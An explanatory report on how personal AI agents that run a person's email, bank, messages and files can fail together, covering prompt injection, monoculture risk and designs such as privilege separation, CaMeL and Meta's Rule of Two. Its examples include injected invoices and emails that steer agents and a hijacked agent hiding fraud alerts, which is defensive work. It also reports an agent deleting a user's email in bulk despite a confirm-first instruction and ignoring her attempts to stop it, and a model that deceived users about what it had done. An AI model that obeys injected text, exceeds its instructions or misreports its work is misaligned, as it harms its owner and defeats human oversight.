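# Correlated failure when one AI agent runs a person's email, money, messages and files

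## What a personal agent can reach, and when failures count as correlated

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person through that person's own accounts, such as email, bank, messages and files. An agent can look up the facts, write an email and send it, whereas a chatbot drafts the email and leaves the user to send it (Bhatia, 2026, *I've been using an AI agent for a month*). Several companies made such agents widely available in 2026, and millions of people now use the same few products.

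Letting one agent run a person's email, money, messages and files makes correlated failure more likely, meaning failures that happen together more often than they would if each had a separate cause. The person can lose everything the agent has access to at once. A flaw in a product that millions of people run can also affect many of them on the same day.

### How an agent gets its reach

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent framework is software that gives the model tools, memory and stored credentials, and many users run the same framework in the same form. The model writes out a next step, such as opening a message or filling in a form. The framework carries out that step in the user's name and returns the result to the model, which then picks another step. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop in OpenClaw, an open-source framework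 that can run commands on the user's own computer.

An agent needs access to a person's accounts to act in their name. The crudest method is to give it a username and password. Under Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), users may share theirs so that the startup's assistant can sign in to other companies' sites for them. Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can fetch logins from ChatGPT's own password manager or from 1Password. A tidier method is an access token, a string of characters that a service issues once the user clicks "allow" and that lets the software use the service from then on without a password. Tokens can give access to several services at once. For example, a user who links a Google Workspace account to Instinct gives it access to Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides and Tasks together.

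Memory also adds to an agent's reach. OpenClaw agents keep the current conversation in short-term memory, and past dealings and the user's preferences in long-term memory. Some of what an agent reads in the user's accounts therefore ends up in its memory, and someone who gains access to that memory may not need the account logins. Memory also lasts, and Tech Brew's *The AI agent craze is molting into a security nightmare* warns that the effects of malware may remain in an agent after its owner removes the malware.

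The products also differ in how far the agent may go before it has to ask. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot spots a price drop on a recent purchase but starts the refund request only after the user approves. Muse, Meta's agent, makes purchases through a connector from Plaid, a firm that links payment apps to bank accounts, according to Сизов's *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (2026). Instinct can operate websites, read verification codes and use bank cards to finish a task, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026). Verification codes exist so that a stolen password is not enough to log in, but an agent that knows the password and can read the codes has both.

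### The products and how many people use them

OpenClaw, the oldest of the leading four, came out in November 2025 under an earlier name. It runs on the user's own machine and, according to Krebs on Security (2026), is most useful with complete access to its owner's digital life. It has no reliable user count, and one would be hard to make because anyone can install a copy without telling anybody. Wang and colleagues cite the figure that circulates, 330,000 "stars" on the code-hosting site GitHub, but stars are closer to bookmarks than to users.

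Meta released Muse on 8 September 2026. By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up and a quarter of them used it daily, according to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal figures from some weeks after the launch, which put weekly use at a little over 4 million people, about 3 million of whom typed at least one request. The number of active users matters for an outage, because they are the ones who would notice it. For a break-in, the number of people who set Muse up may be the better guide, because an agent that someone set up and forgot may still hold its tokens.

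OpenAI introduced Dots on 29 September 2026, at first only for subscribers on its more expensive plans. On 2 December it extended access to subscribers on the $20-a-month plan and to users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) does not give the number of users.

Instinct had not formally launched when *Two new AI assistants have Silicon Valley buzzing* (Heath, 2026) described it on 21 August, and new users still needed an invitation code at the start of October. Its founder, Noah Shinn, has published growth rates but no total number of users. The company began with about 200 friends and relatives and was growing by about 10 per cent a day in late September. Shinn also said in an interview, summarised in *“用户日增速10%”！成立仅1年，“当红个人AI代理”Instinct估值已达100亿美元* (龙玥), that 40 per cent of users had shared a credit card within three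 weeks of joining. If that figure is anywhere near typical, people give agents a means of payment soon after they start using them.

### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

An agent reads things that strangers wrote. Prompt injection is text placed in an email, web page or file that an agent wrongly obeys as an instruction. This can happen because the owner's request and a stranger's email reach the language model as text in the same context, and the model does not reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from other text. In a chatbot the result is a bad answer, but in an agent, as Wang and colleagues stress, the altered goal can steer every later step, including which tools the agent uses.

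The best-known rule of thumb for when this becomes dangerous is the "lethal trifecta", which the programmer Simon Willison set out in June 2025. An agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. If any one of these is missing, an attacker cannot complete the theft, because the agent has no private data to steal, never reads the attacker's instructions or cannot send the data out.

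A single email account combines three risks for a personal agent: anyone can write to the inbox, it is full of private information, and the agent can use it to send information out. *Agentic Email* (2026), an essay on Martin Fowler's software site, makes this point and describes one person's safer but much less useful setup, in which the agent can read mail but has no internet connection and leaves draft replies in a plain text file for a human to check.

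The trifecta should be used only as a test for theft, because an agent that cannot send anything out can still follow instructions in a stranger's document to delete files.

### Three kinds of failure

An agent can fail its owner even without an attack. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the security expert Hed Kovetz worried that agents "could be taken advantage of" and that they could go beyond what their owners told them to do. Loss of service is also a failure.

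Attacks include prompt injection and theft of data the agent has stored. In early 2026, the penetration tester Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw installations whose control pages were exposed to the internet. He warned that a misconfigured control page lets outsiders read every credential the agent uses.

An agent can cause harm by its own error, without an attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, watched an OpenClaw agent delete her email in bulk although she had told it to confirm before acting. She could not stop it by sending messages from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

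Loss of service means that the agent, or something it depends on, stops working, so that bills it was supposed to pay, for example, go unpaid. A near miss occurred in Muse's first week, when purchases exceeded expectations by so much that Meta had to get its payment processor, Stripe, to raise credit limits. If Stripe had not raised them, shopping would presumably have stalled for many Muse users at once, even without an attack or a mistake by any agent.

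It matters to keep the three apart because a remedy for one can be useless against another. A filter that catches injected text doesn't help in an outage. An approval button would have saved Yue's inbox, but it doesn't help once a stranger has someone's stored passwords.

### Two scales, and what people share

Correlated failure can affect one person or a population. One person's email, bank account and files might all fail on the same afternoon, or many people might lose the same thing together, even if each loses only one account. Engineers call the single fault or event behind such a cluster a common cause. A component's blast radius is everything that its failure or takeover can harm. A monoculture is a population in which most members run the same software and so share its flaws.

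Correlated failure can be a risk at one scale and not the other. Someone who writes a private agent and gives it every password creates a severe risk across their own accounts but adds nothing to the risk across people. If ten million people each let the same product handle only their calendars, the risk is severe across people but absent across any one person's accounts. The risk at each scale depends on which layers the accounts, or the people, share.

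| Shared layer | One person's accounts | Many people |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Fail together if one model handles them all | Fail together if their agents call the same model |
| Framework | Fail together if one installation serves them all | Fail together if they run the same flawed version |
| Add-ons | Fail together if the add-on can reach whatever the agent can | Fail together if they installed the same add-on |
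| Provider | Fail together when the company has an outage or closes the user's account | Fail together in an outage or a break-in, but not when the company closes one account |
| Credentials | Fail together if one store holds them all | Usually fail separately, unless one company stores credentials for many customers |

The credential layer mostly affects one person at a time, because one person's bank password doesn't open anyone else's account. But if a company keeps its customers' logins on its own servers, a single breach can expose many people at once.

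Agents can share one of the other layers without sharing them all. OpenClaw lets its users choose among models from several companies, so two users can share a framework but not a model. Two owners of Dots share the framework, the provider and largely the models, although since November OpenAI has routed different tasks to different models to save computing power. Just before Dots appeared, OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). If Dots had used that model, all their owners would have been relying on the same untrustworthy model to tell them about their own affairs.

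### The same average, a different worst case

Suppose a person has two accounts, email and bank, and each has a 1 per cent chance of loss each year. If each account has its own agent and the two agents share nothing, the chance of losing both is 1 per cent of 1 per cent, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose one agent runs both accounts, and the only danger is a takeover of that agent, in which the owner loses both. If the chance of a takeover is also 1 per cent a year, the chance of losing both is 1 in 100.

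The expected number of lost accounts is 0.02 a year in both arrangements, so the average doesn't show how their risks differ. A single agent gives its owner a slightly better chance of a year with no loss, 99 per cent against about 98 per cent with two agents, but it makes losing both accounts a hundred times likelier.

Most real cases lie between independent losses, where the correlation ρ is 0, and losses that always occur together, where ρ is 1. If each of two accounts has probability p of being lost, the chance of losing both is p² + ρp(1 − p), while the expected number of losses is 2p whatever the value of ρ. When individual losses are rare, even a small correlation makes losing both much more likely. With p at 1 per cent, a correlation of 0.1 makes it about eleven times as likely as it would be with no correlation.

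The same arithmetic holds for a population. If 10 million people each face a separate 1 per cent annual risk of failure, about 100,000 of them suffer one each year, and that number barely changes from year to year. If the whole risk comes from one flaw they share, the average is still 100,000 a year, but nobody is affected in 99 years out of 100 and all 10 million are affected in the remaining year.

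All of this assumes that p is fixed, but much of the disagreement is about how p changes with the number of agents. Someone who favours a single agent can argue that p falls when there is only one thing to guard, while someone who favours several can argue that p for the bank account rises when the agent that controls it also reads mail from strangers.

### Why losing both costs more than twice as much

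Losing two accounts together does more than twice the harm of losing one, because people use one account to recover another. Correlation therefore matters even to a person who cares only about the average harm. Many services let customers reset a lost password by email, so a person who loses the bank login but keeps the email can get back in, often within minutes. Someone who has taken over both accounts can request the reset, collect the message and keep the owner out.

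The loss also becomes harder to notice. O'Reilly pointed out that an attacker who controls someone's agent can filter what that person sees, dropping some messages and changing others before they appear. If a customer sees the bank's fraud alerts only through the agent, the attacker can hide them.

A rough calculation can assign 1 unit of harm to losing either account alone and 10 to losing both, because losing both removes the means of recovery. With the odds above, the expected harm is about 0.021 units a year with separate agents. With one agent it is 0.1, nearly five times as much, although the expected number of lost accounts is the same. The 10 is a guess, and someone with a good bank branch nearby might put it at 3. Correlation increases the expected harm for any figure above 2.

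Something similar is probably true of populations of users. A support desk that can restore one customer's account in an hour could not do so for a million customers who write in on the same morning.

There are four main views on what to do about correlated failure. One is to keep a single agent and guard it well. Another is to divide a person's accounts among several agents, each confined to its own compartment. A compartment is a set of accounts, credentials and memory that only one of the person's agents can reach. A third view, held by those who worry most about monoculture, is to have people use different software, so that no single flaw affects most of them. The fourth is to withhold certain powers, such as moving large sums of money, from every agent, however well guarded.

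## The case for one well-guarded agent

Software security experts are scarce. If a few of them guard one system properly, its users may be safer than if the same experts divide their time among several systems and have too little for any of them. Bruce Schneier made this argument about ordinary computers in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* in 2010, although in 2003 he had joined Dan Geer and others in warning that Microsoft's dominance left everyone open to the same attacks.

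A company that runs half its machines on Windows and half on Linux needs staff who know both. Schneier argued that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two set up by less expert administrators. He also wrote that, in monoculture terms, "two is little better than one". A company with two operating systems can still lose half its machines to a single flaw, whereas South American farmers grow hundreds of varieties of potato, so a disease that kills one variety leaves most of the crop standing.

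Schneier also argued that a mixed network can be less secure than a uniform one, because an attacker can target the weakest component. This is true when breaking into one component gives access to the others, as it can with one person's accounts, where control of the email leads to the bank login. The argument doesn't apply across strangers, because taking over one person's agent doesn't help an attacker take over another's, and a badly made product mainly endangers the people who use it.

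His point about natural variety applies less well to personal agents. The Storm worm, a piece of malware, could have infected more than a billion computers but reached only 1 to 10 million. Computers with the same operating system still had different firewalls, antivirus programs and updates. OpenClaw users have some of that variety because they run their copies on their own machines. Muse users have much less, because Meta sets up the computer that each copy runs on.

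Schneier still called monoculture dangerous, but he thought effort spent protecting the systems people already had would do more good than making those systems different.

### How attackers respond to a defence

In 2007 the US Air Force was planning to buy only desktop computers that ran virtually the same versions of the same software. That October, 18 speakers from industry and universities met to discuss the risks. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell, reported the results in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008). They considered what attackers would do once a defence was in place and divided attacks into three classes. The last column of the table applies these classes to personal agents, which did not exist at the time.

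| Attack | Weakness it exploits | Effect of a monoculture | Example with a personal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A mistake by whoever installed or set up the software | Fewer openings, because experts can perfect one setup | An owner leaves the agent's control page open to the internet |
| Technology | A programming or design error by the software's maker | One method of attack works on every copy | A bug lets one user reach parts of the provider's systems that should be closed |
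| Trust | A wrong assumption about whom or what the system can rely on | Little protection | An agent acts on a stranger's email as if its owner had written it |

Birman and Schneider expected attackers to use the easiest method that still works, which they believed was the configuration attack, one that takes advantage of mistakes in how a machine is set up. In a mixed network every machine has its own setup, and at least one is bound to be wrong. A single approved setup removes most of those mistakes. Attackers then turn to flaws in the software itself, and a monoculture is more vulnerable to these because an exploit (a working way to use a flaw) works on every machine.

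Variety, the obvious remedy for correlated failure, also gives an attacker more ways into a network, because each kind of machine has its own flaws. If the machines accept each other's requests with few checks, one compromised machine is enough to reach the rest. Birman and Schneider therefore advised the Air Force to go ahead with the monoculture, vary the copies automatically, and redesign its networks so that machines relied on each other less. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), they called a monoculture with automated diversity "a very sensible defense".

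Their ranking of the threats was an educated guess, because the workshop had no data on how common configuration attacks were. If those attacks were rare, most of the benefit of a monoculture would disappear. OpenClaw's early history is consistent with their guess. The hundreds of exposed control pages that O'Reilly found resulted from setup mistakes, and an owner of a Muse or a Dot has no such page to leave open.

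### Automated diversity, and what it could mean for a language model

Automated diversity makes each copy of a program different in ways that its user never notices. The best-known form randomises where things sit in the computer's memory. Windows Vista did this for the operating system itself, which is why Birman and Schneider urged the Air Force to move to it quickly from Windows XP. It works as follows:

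1. A program keeps its code and data at numbered locations in memory.
2. Many exploits depend on those numbers. If every copy has the same layout, an attacker who has studied one copy knows them all.
3. The system picks a random layout when it loads the program and adjusts the program's own references to match, so the program runs as before.
4. An exploit written for a different layout lands in the wrong place, and the program usually crashes within a few instructions.

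Suppose there are 65,536 equally likely layouts, and an attacker tries one exploit once on each of 10 million copies. It works on about 150, whereas without randomisation it would have worked on all 10 million. Most of the other copies crash, which Birman and Schneider counted as a serious drawback because the defence turns break-ins into outages. An attacker who can keep trying will also eventually hit the right layout, and the record a program leaves when it crashes may reveal the layout.

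The software around an agent's model can benefit from randomisation like any other software. The model itself is harder to protect this way because its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to text, are identical in every copy. Prompt injection depends on how the model interprets text, which a new memory layout doesn't change.

Birman and Schneider described a similar problem with email and web standards. They warned that diversity does not protect against an attacker who exploits what an interface is meant to do, rather than a mistake in its implementation. An agent's interface is ordinary language. Randomising memory works because attackers rely on details that honest users never touch. But in prompt injection, the attacker relies on the model following written instructions, as the owner does, so it is hard to disrupt the attacker without also disrupting the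 owner.

A provider could try to make its agents less likely to fail together by wording each one's standing instructions differently. This takes little work, but an email that fools the model under one wording may well fool it under another. Training several versions of the model might help more, but the provider would have to test and repair every version, which would lose part of the advantage of having one system.

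Another kind of randomisation gives each copy of a program its own secret encoding for instructions, so that an intruder's code turns into gibberish. A provider could likewise attach a secret mark to everything the owner writes and train the model to take instructions only from marked text. But the model would still read unmarked email and may be influenced by it, whereas a processor can't run code in the wrong encoding. None of these substitutes has the clear logic that makes memory randomisation work.

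### What one agent and one provider can offer

A person who uses one agent has a single set of permissions to review and one activity log to read when something goes wrong. If a fake invoice arrives by email on Monday and the agent pays it on Tuesday, the log shows both events in order. With one company's agent reading the mail and another's paying the bills, the two events would be in separate logs, and the owner would have to notice that they were connected.

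Using one provider for many people has other benefits. A strange email in one inbox looks like junk, but a company that finds the same email in 50,000 inboxes within an hour knows that an attack is under way and can block it for everyone. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) lists measures for organisations that deploy agents, including sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment), giving it only the access it needs, and watching for unusual behaviour. Few households could do all of this. When OpenAI runs OpenClaw-style persistent agents in-house, it adds sandboxing, automatic review and monitoring. Someone who installs OpenClaw on a laptop is unlikely to build any of these.

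Testing also costs less per person when many people share the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model that Dots used at launch, includes outside evaluations that no individual user could arrange, by the UK AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

A provider can also repair every copy at once. OpenAI did something like this for the agent in Atlas, its web browser. After its automated testing found a new class of prompt injection, the company released a retrained model with stronger safeguards around it. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, the testers are language models that OpenAI trains to find attacks that unfold over many steps. OpenAI uses each successful attack in the next round of training. Some providers make repairs faster than others, but a person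 who runs a home-made agent has no such process.

### What Meta and OpenAI have built

Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta designed Muse on the assumption that the agent may already be under attack. Each user gets a cloud virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer. The agent and the user's files sit in an isolated "cell" inside that machine, and the security services run outside the cell, so someone who gains full control of the cell doesn't automatically control the rest of the machine.

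Separate models and classifiers check the main model's inputs and outputs, partly to catch prompt injection. All of the agent's traffic with the outside world passes through a component called Sentinel, which the agent can't override. The agent never handles real credentials. It uses surrogate tokens, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, and the passwords and payment details stay in encrypted vaults.

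Someone who tricks the agent into revealing everything it holds should get surrogate tokens that don't work elsewhere, and the owner can end the attack by shutting the agent down. But a hijacked agent can still request a payment, which will go through if Sentinel allows it. Sentinel therefore has to distinguish a fraudulent payment from one the owner wanted, although both come from the same agent with the same permissions.

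Even this single agent depends on separation. Meta separates the model from the credentials, whereas someone who divides accounts among agents would separate email from the bank account.

Sheasha writes that Muse "can and will still make mistakes" and that Meta's own staff had some bad experiences when they first let it run unattended. Meta pays outsiders up to $300,000 for reporting a flaw, and up to $130,000 if the flaw is a prompt injection that succeeds against one user.

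OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a protected workspace for each Dot, secure sign-ins, "Custom Rules" for owners' preferences, and a separate check before a Dot acts. A Dot asks for approval before sensitive actions (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*), and it has only read-only tools when it looks for ways to help unprompted (Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*). That should keep it from deleting files or paying anyone while its owner is asleep. But it still reads strangers' messages then, and whatever ends up in its memory could influence later work, when it has more powers.

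Tests show that some injections still get through. Mathrubhumi reports that prompt injections occasionally got past Muse's guardrails before its launch, but gives no rate. OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Sol are 99.99 per cent robustness against direct attacks and 97.13 per cent against indirect ones, which reach the model through outside content such as emails and web pages (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). These scores are for a model, not for Dots, which launched on GPT-6 Astra and have further checks around the model.

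If 97.13 per cent is the share of indirect attacks that the model resisted, about 1 in 35 succeeded. That average fits two very different situations. Each attack might work on about 1 agent in 35, so an email to 10 million people would hijack about 290,000 agents. Or 1 attack in 35 might work on nearly every agent, so an attacker who found it could hijack almost all 10 million. Identical weights make a near-universal attack more plausible, though differences in what the agents remember and are allowed to do would presumably protect some of their owners.

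The attacks also change. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective ones increasingly resemble social engineering, the deception con artists use on people, more than commands to override the agent's instructions. Birman and Schneider would have expected this, because attackers look for misplaced trust once crude methods fail. A high score against last year's attacks may therefore be a poor guide to how well an agent will resist new ones.

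### One defender for everyone

Central defence puts every user behind the same defender, so a mistake by that defender affects all of them. Meta came close to such a mistake. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reports a flaw that could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal Meta databases. A "VM escape" is a way out of the virtual machine meant to contain each user. Birman and Schneider had warned the Air Force of the same weakness in 2008, since software that separates many servers on shared hardware is itself a monoculture, and an attacker who breaks it can reach all of them. Meta fixed the flaw in time, which counts in favour of central defence, but if it had launched a few days earlier, the flaw might still have been open.

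A large user base also attracts more determined attackers. Stealing $100 from each of 1 per cent of Muse's 10 million users would yield $10 million, more than thirty times Meta's largest reward for reporting a flaw. A smaller reward can still attract researchers, because it is legal and many of them would never rob anyone. Meta's security budget can also grow with its user base, but an attacker needs only one serious flaw that Meta has missed.

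Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) separates how likely a failure is from how much damage it could do. Better safeguards and training have steadily reduced the likelihood, but the potential damage has grown as people give agents more access. Guarding a single agent well makes failure less likely, but each account its owner connects adds to the damage a failure could do. The safeguards would also have to keep working for years. One expert told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection would remain a long-term problem, and other security researchers doubted that the benefits of such deep access were worth the risk.

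The best argument for one well-guarded agent is that most users can't protect themselves, so without it they would often have no protection. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Simon Willison (2025) doubts that the average computer user ever learned to avoid viruses. He thinks efforts to stop them have gone much better on phones, where the platforms tightly restrict what software can do.

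Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved about 93 per cent of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But many of these users write software for a living, and people who use an agent to book dentist appointments are unlikely to check more carefully.

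This reply is a good reason to leave the defence to experts, but a weaker reason to give one agent every account, because the provider can apply its expertise to any number of agents. A person could in principle have two Dots, one for email and one for money, and OpenAI could patch both on the same day. That person would lose the single log and single set of permissions, and would have to decide what information the two agents may share.

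## The case for dividing a person's accounts among separate agents

Dividing a person's accounts among separate agents limits the damage from a hijacking, even when every filter fails, because the attacker gets only what the hijacked agent holds. If one agent has the email and another has the bank account, an attacker who takes over the email agent must find another way to the money. Full separation is difficult, though, because bills arrive in the inbox and are paid from the bank account, so something has to pass between the two agents.

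The idea of dividing access is much older than AI agents. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the principle of least privilege, under which each program gets only the access its job requires. In 2003 Niels Provos and two colleagues applied it to OpenSSH, software for logging in to distant computers. All of OpenSSH had run with full control of the machine, so a bug anywhere in it could give an intruder the same control. They moved most of the code, including the part that deals with strangers, into a process with almost no rights, and kept the rights in a small process that answers only a few fixed requests. This design is called privilege separation. Qubes OS, a desktop operating system, extends the idea to everything a person does on a computer. Banking, work and unknown attachments can each have their own virtual machine, and text moves between them only when the user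 presses a special key combination.

Many personal agents resemble OpenSSH before it was split into processes with different privileges. In OpenClaw and similar frameworks, an add-on that needs to read one settings file can read every file the agent can reach, according to *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026). Phone apps, by contrast, must request access to the camera and contacts separately. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) proposes separate permissions for agents' add-ons too and notes that this is still uncommon.

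### One invoice, one agent

Suppose a plumber emails an invoice for $180 and the account owner tells a single agent to pay it. The agent opens the inbox, reads the invoice, logs in to the bank and sends $180 to the account number on the invoice, with no further action from the owner.

A criminal could forge that invoice in two ways. A trapped invoice contains instructions for the agent to do something the owner never asked for, such as sending out the owner's tax files. A false invoice only lists a stranger's account number under the plumber's name. A single agent may be deceived by either, but the trapped invoice is worse because the criminal can use it to misuse everything the agent has access to.

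### One agent for each domain

The most obvious division is by domain, with one agent for email, one for money and one for files, each with its own logins and memory. Separate memory matters as much as separate logins, because if the email agent can write to memory that the money agent reads, text from a stranger's email can reach the money agent.

*IsolateGPT* (2024) describes a system like this. Each app runs in isolation, and the user has to consent before one app receives data from another or sends data to an outside server. With the plumber's invoice, the email agent would find the bill and ask to pass on a name, an account number and an amount. Once the user approved, the bank agent would pay without seeing the email.

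The approval is useful only if the agent can't give it itself. *Who Asked for My Data?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phone apps, recommends a trusted confirmation screen that the agent cannot answer for the user. It also argues that permission to view data should not imply permission to disclose it. For example, an email agent may need to read a bank statement to answer a question about it, but it should not be allowed to forward the statement for that reason.

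An invoice containing malicious instructions could still do a lot of damage within the email compartment, which has all three parts of the lethal trifecta (private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out). The hijacked email agent couldn't access the tax files or use the bank agent's credentials to log in to the bank, but it could change the account number it gives the owner. It might also get into the bank account through a password reset.

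### Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

Another approach divides the work on each task. One language model reads what strangers wrote, and a different one decides what to do. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a "privileged" model that can use tools but never sees untrusted text, and a "quarantined" model that reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software and not a language model, carries things between them. The plumber's invoice would go through as follows:

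1. The owner tells the privileged model to pay the plumber's latest invoice.
2. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email. The controller stores the text under a label, such as VAR1, and shows the privileged model only the label.
3. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, which picks out the account number and the amount. The controller stores these as VAR2 and VAR3.
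4. The privileged model asks the controller to pay VAR3 to VAR2.
5. The controller puts in the real values and makes the payment.

Only labels go back to the privileged model, except that the quarantined model may return an answer from a fixed set. For example, it may return yes or no to "Is this an invoice?", because the controller can check that the reply is one of those two words.

Malicious instructions in an invoice never reach the model that has the tools, so they can't add a step such as opening the tax files. But they can affect what the quarantined model extracts from the invoice. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind described this weakness in 2025 with the example of an owner who wants to send a document to Bob. An attacker who tampers with the notes containing Bob's address can have the document sent elsewhere, even though the plan contains only the steps the owner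 wanted.

Their own system, CaMeL, adds a record of where each value came from. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model turns the owner's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks which values derive from which others, and applies rules before each action. For example, a rule may let it send an email without asking the owner only if the owner trusts the address. An injection can still change a value, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes, but the rules are meant to limit what a changed value can do.

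In the invoice example, CaMeL's interpreter would record that the account number came from an email. If a rule allowed payments only to known payees, a forged account number would halt the task until the owner approved or refused the payment. A genuine invoice from a plumber the owner had never used would also halt it, because the software cannot tell a genuine new account number from a forged one.

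### Specialists under a coordinator

A person with several specialist agents may not want to talk to each one. A coordinator takes the request, gives each specialist its part and passes the results along. For example, it gets the plumber's bill from the email specialist and sends it to the payment specialist to be paid. The coordinator, which is also a language model, approves this handoff, usually without asking anyone.

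How well separate agents isolate a person's accounts depends on the setup. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found no isolation of credentials in the agents it examined. They kept credentials in settings that every sub-agent inherits, so a coordinator with five helpers may isolate the accounts no better than a single agent would. To separate the accounts, someone has to give each specialist agent its own logins and make sure the coordinator has none of them.

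The format of the specialists' replies also matters. If the email specialist returns free prose, an invoice containing malicious instructions may influence the coordinator, which directs all the other agents. If it returns only fixed fields, ordinary software can check that the amount is a number. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives a stricter example about collecting a month's invoices for an accounts department. A separate model looks at each file and may answer only whether it contains an invoice. The most a malicious file can do is get itself counted as an invoice, which its author could also have achieved by writing a realistic fake invoice.

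### Where each arrangement stops the forgery

| Arrangement | Trapped invoice | False invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Can reach email, bank and files | Money goes to the stranger unless the agent or owner notices |
| One agent for each domain | Can reach the mailbox and change the details it passes on | Stops only if the owner notices the wrong account number |
| Privileged and quarantined models | Cannot add steps but can change the account number or amount | Money goes to the stranger |
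| CaMeL with a list of known payees | Cannot add steps; a changed account number needs the owner's approval | Needs the owner's approval |
| Coordinator that receives free text | May reach everything the specialists can | Money goes to the stranger |
| Coordinator that receives checked fields | Can change the fields | Money goes to the stranger |

Dividing accounts among separate agents helps a lot against an invoice that carries a stranger's instructions, but very little against one that only gives a false account number. The division works by keeping such instructions from reaching an agent with the power to carry them out, and the false invoice contains none. Catching it requires knowing the plumber's real account number. A list of payees the owner has used before would be enough, and a single agent could use the same list.

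Separating the agents mostly limits the harm from an invoice containing malicious instructions to the harm a false invoice could do. An attacker who could have taken the tax files, the mailbox and the savings can get only a fraudulent payment. That is a large improvement in the worst case, provided the payment amount is also limited, because an attacker who can change the account number can presumably change $180 to $18,000.

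### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick way to check any compartment. It lists three properties an agent might have:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

Within one session, an agent should have at most two of the three properties. If the job needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what the agent does. Meta proposes this rule for use until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

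The rule is broader than the lethal trifecta, which covers only theft. Property C includes changing things, so the rule also applies to an agent that deletes files on a stranger's instructions.

Meta's rule excludes the most attractive kind of personal agent, one that reads all incoming mail, knows its owner's affairs and sends replies or payments unattended. In Meta's example, an email bot could follow the rule by reading mail only from trusted senders, or by having a person check any draft that isn't going to a trusted recipient. The read-only setup in *Agentic Email*, which puts drafts in a text file, follows the rule in the same way.

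In the invoice example, dividing the accounts by domain isn't enough to satisfy the rule. The email agent still has all three properties. The bank agent has B and C, so it must not read untrusted text, but an account number copied from a stranger's email is untrusted text. The bank agent can safely accept it only after the number has been checked in some way.

Muse, which Meta released ten months after the rule, buys things and works with outside content and private data, so it can follow the rule only if a person approves its actions or its Sentinel component counts as a reliable check. Meta conceded in 2025 that some popular uses would be hard to fit to the rule, such as background agents, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. It also warned that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or a user who confirms a warning without reading it.

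### What the tests found

Researchers have tested separating reading from acting much more than the other designs. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, used attacks from a public contest in which people tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. Of 22,899 different attacks, 649 worked on a single OpenClaw agent running GPT-5 mini. They ran those 649 against a pair of agents, one that could read mail but not send it and one that could send mail but saw only the first one's summary. Two of the attacks succeeded, and none did when the reading agent had to put its summary into fixed fields. With fixed fields but no second agent, 92 succeeded, so dividing the agent stopped more attacks than the fixed fields did.

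These results probably overstate how well the design works. People wrote the attacks to beat one agent, and Cheng and Tsao didn't test any written to beat two. Some of the 649 might also have failed on a second try against the same single agent, because a model doesn't always respond the same way twice. In addition, 63.7 per cent of the injections still reached the summaries in some form, and although they had no effect on the second agent, better-written ones might.

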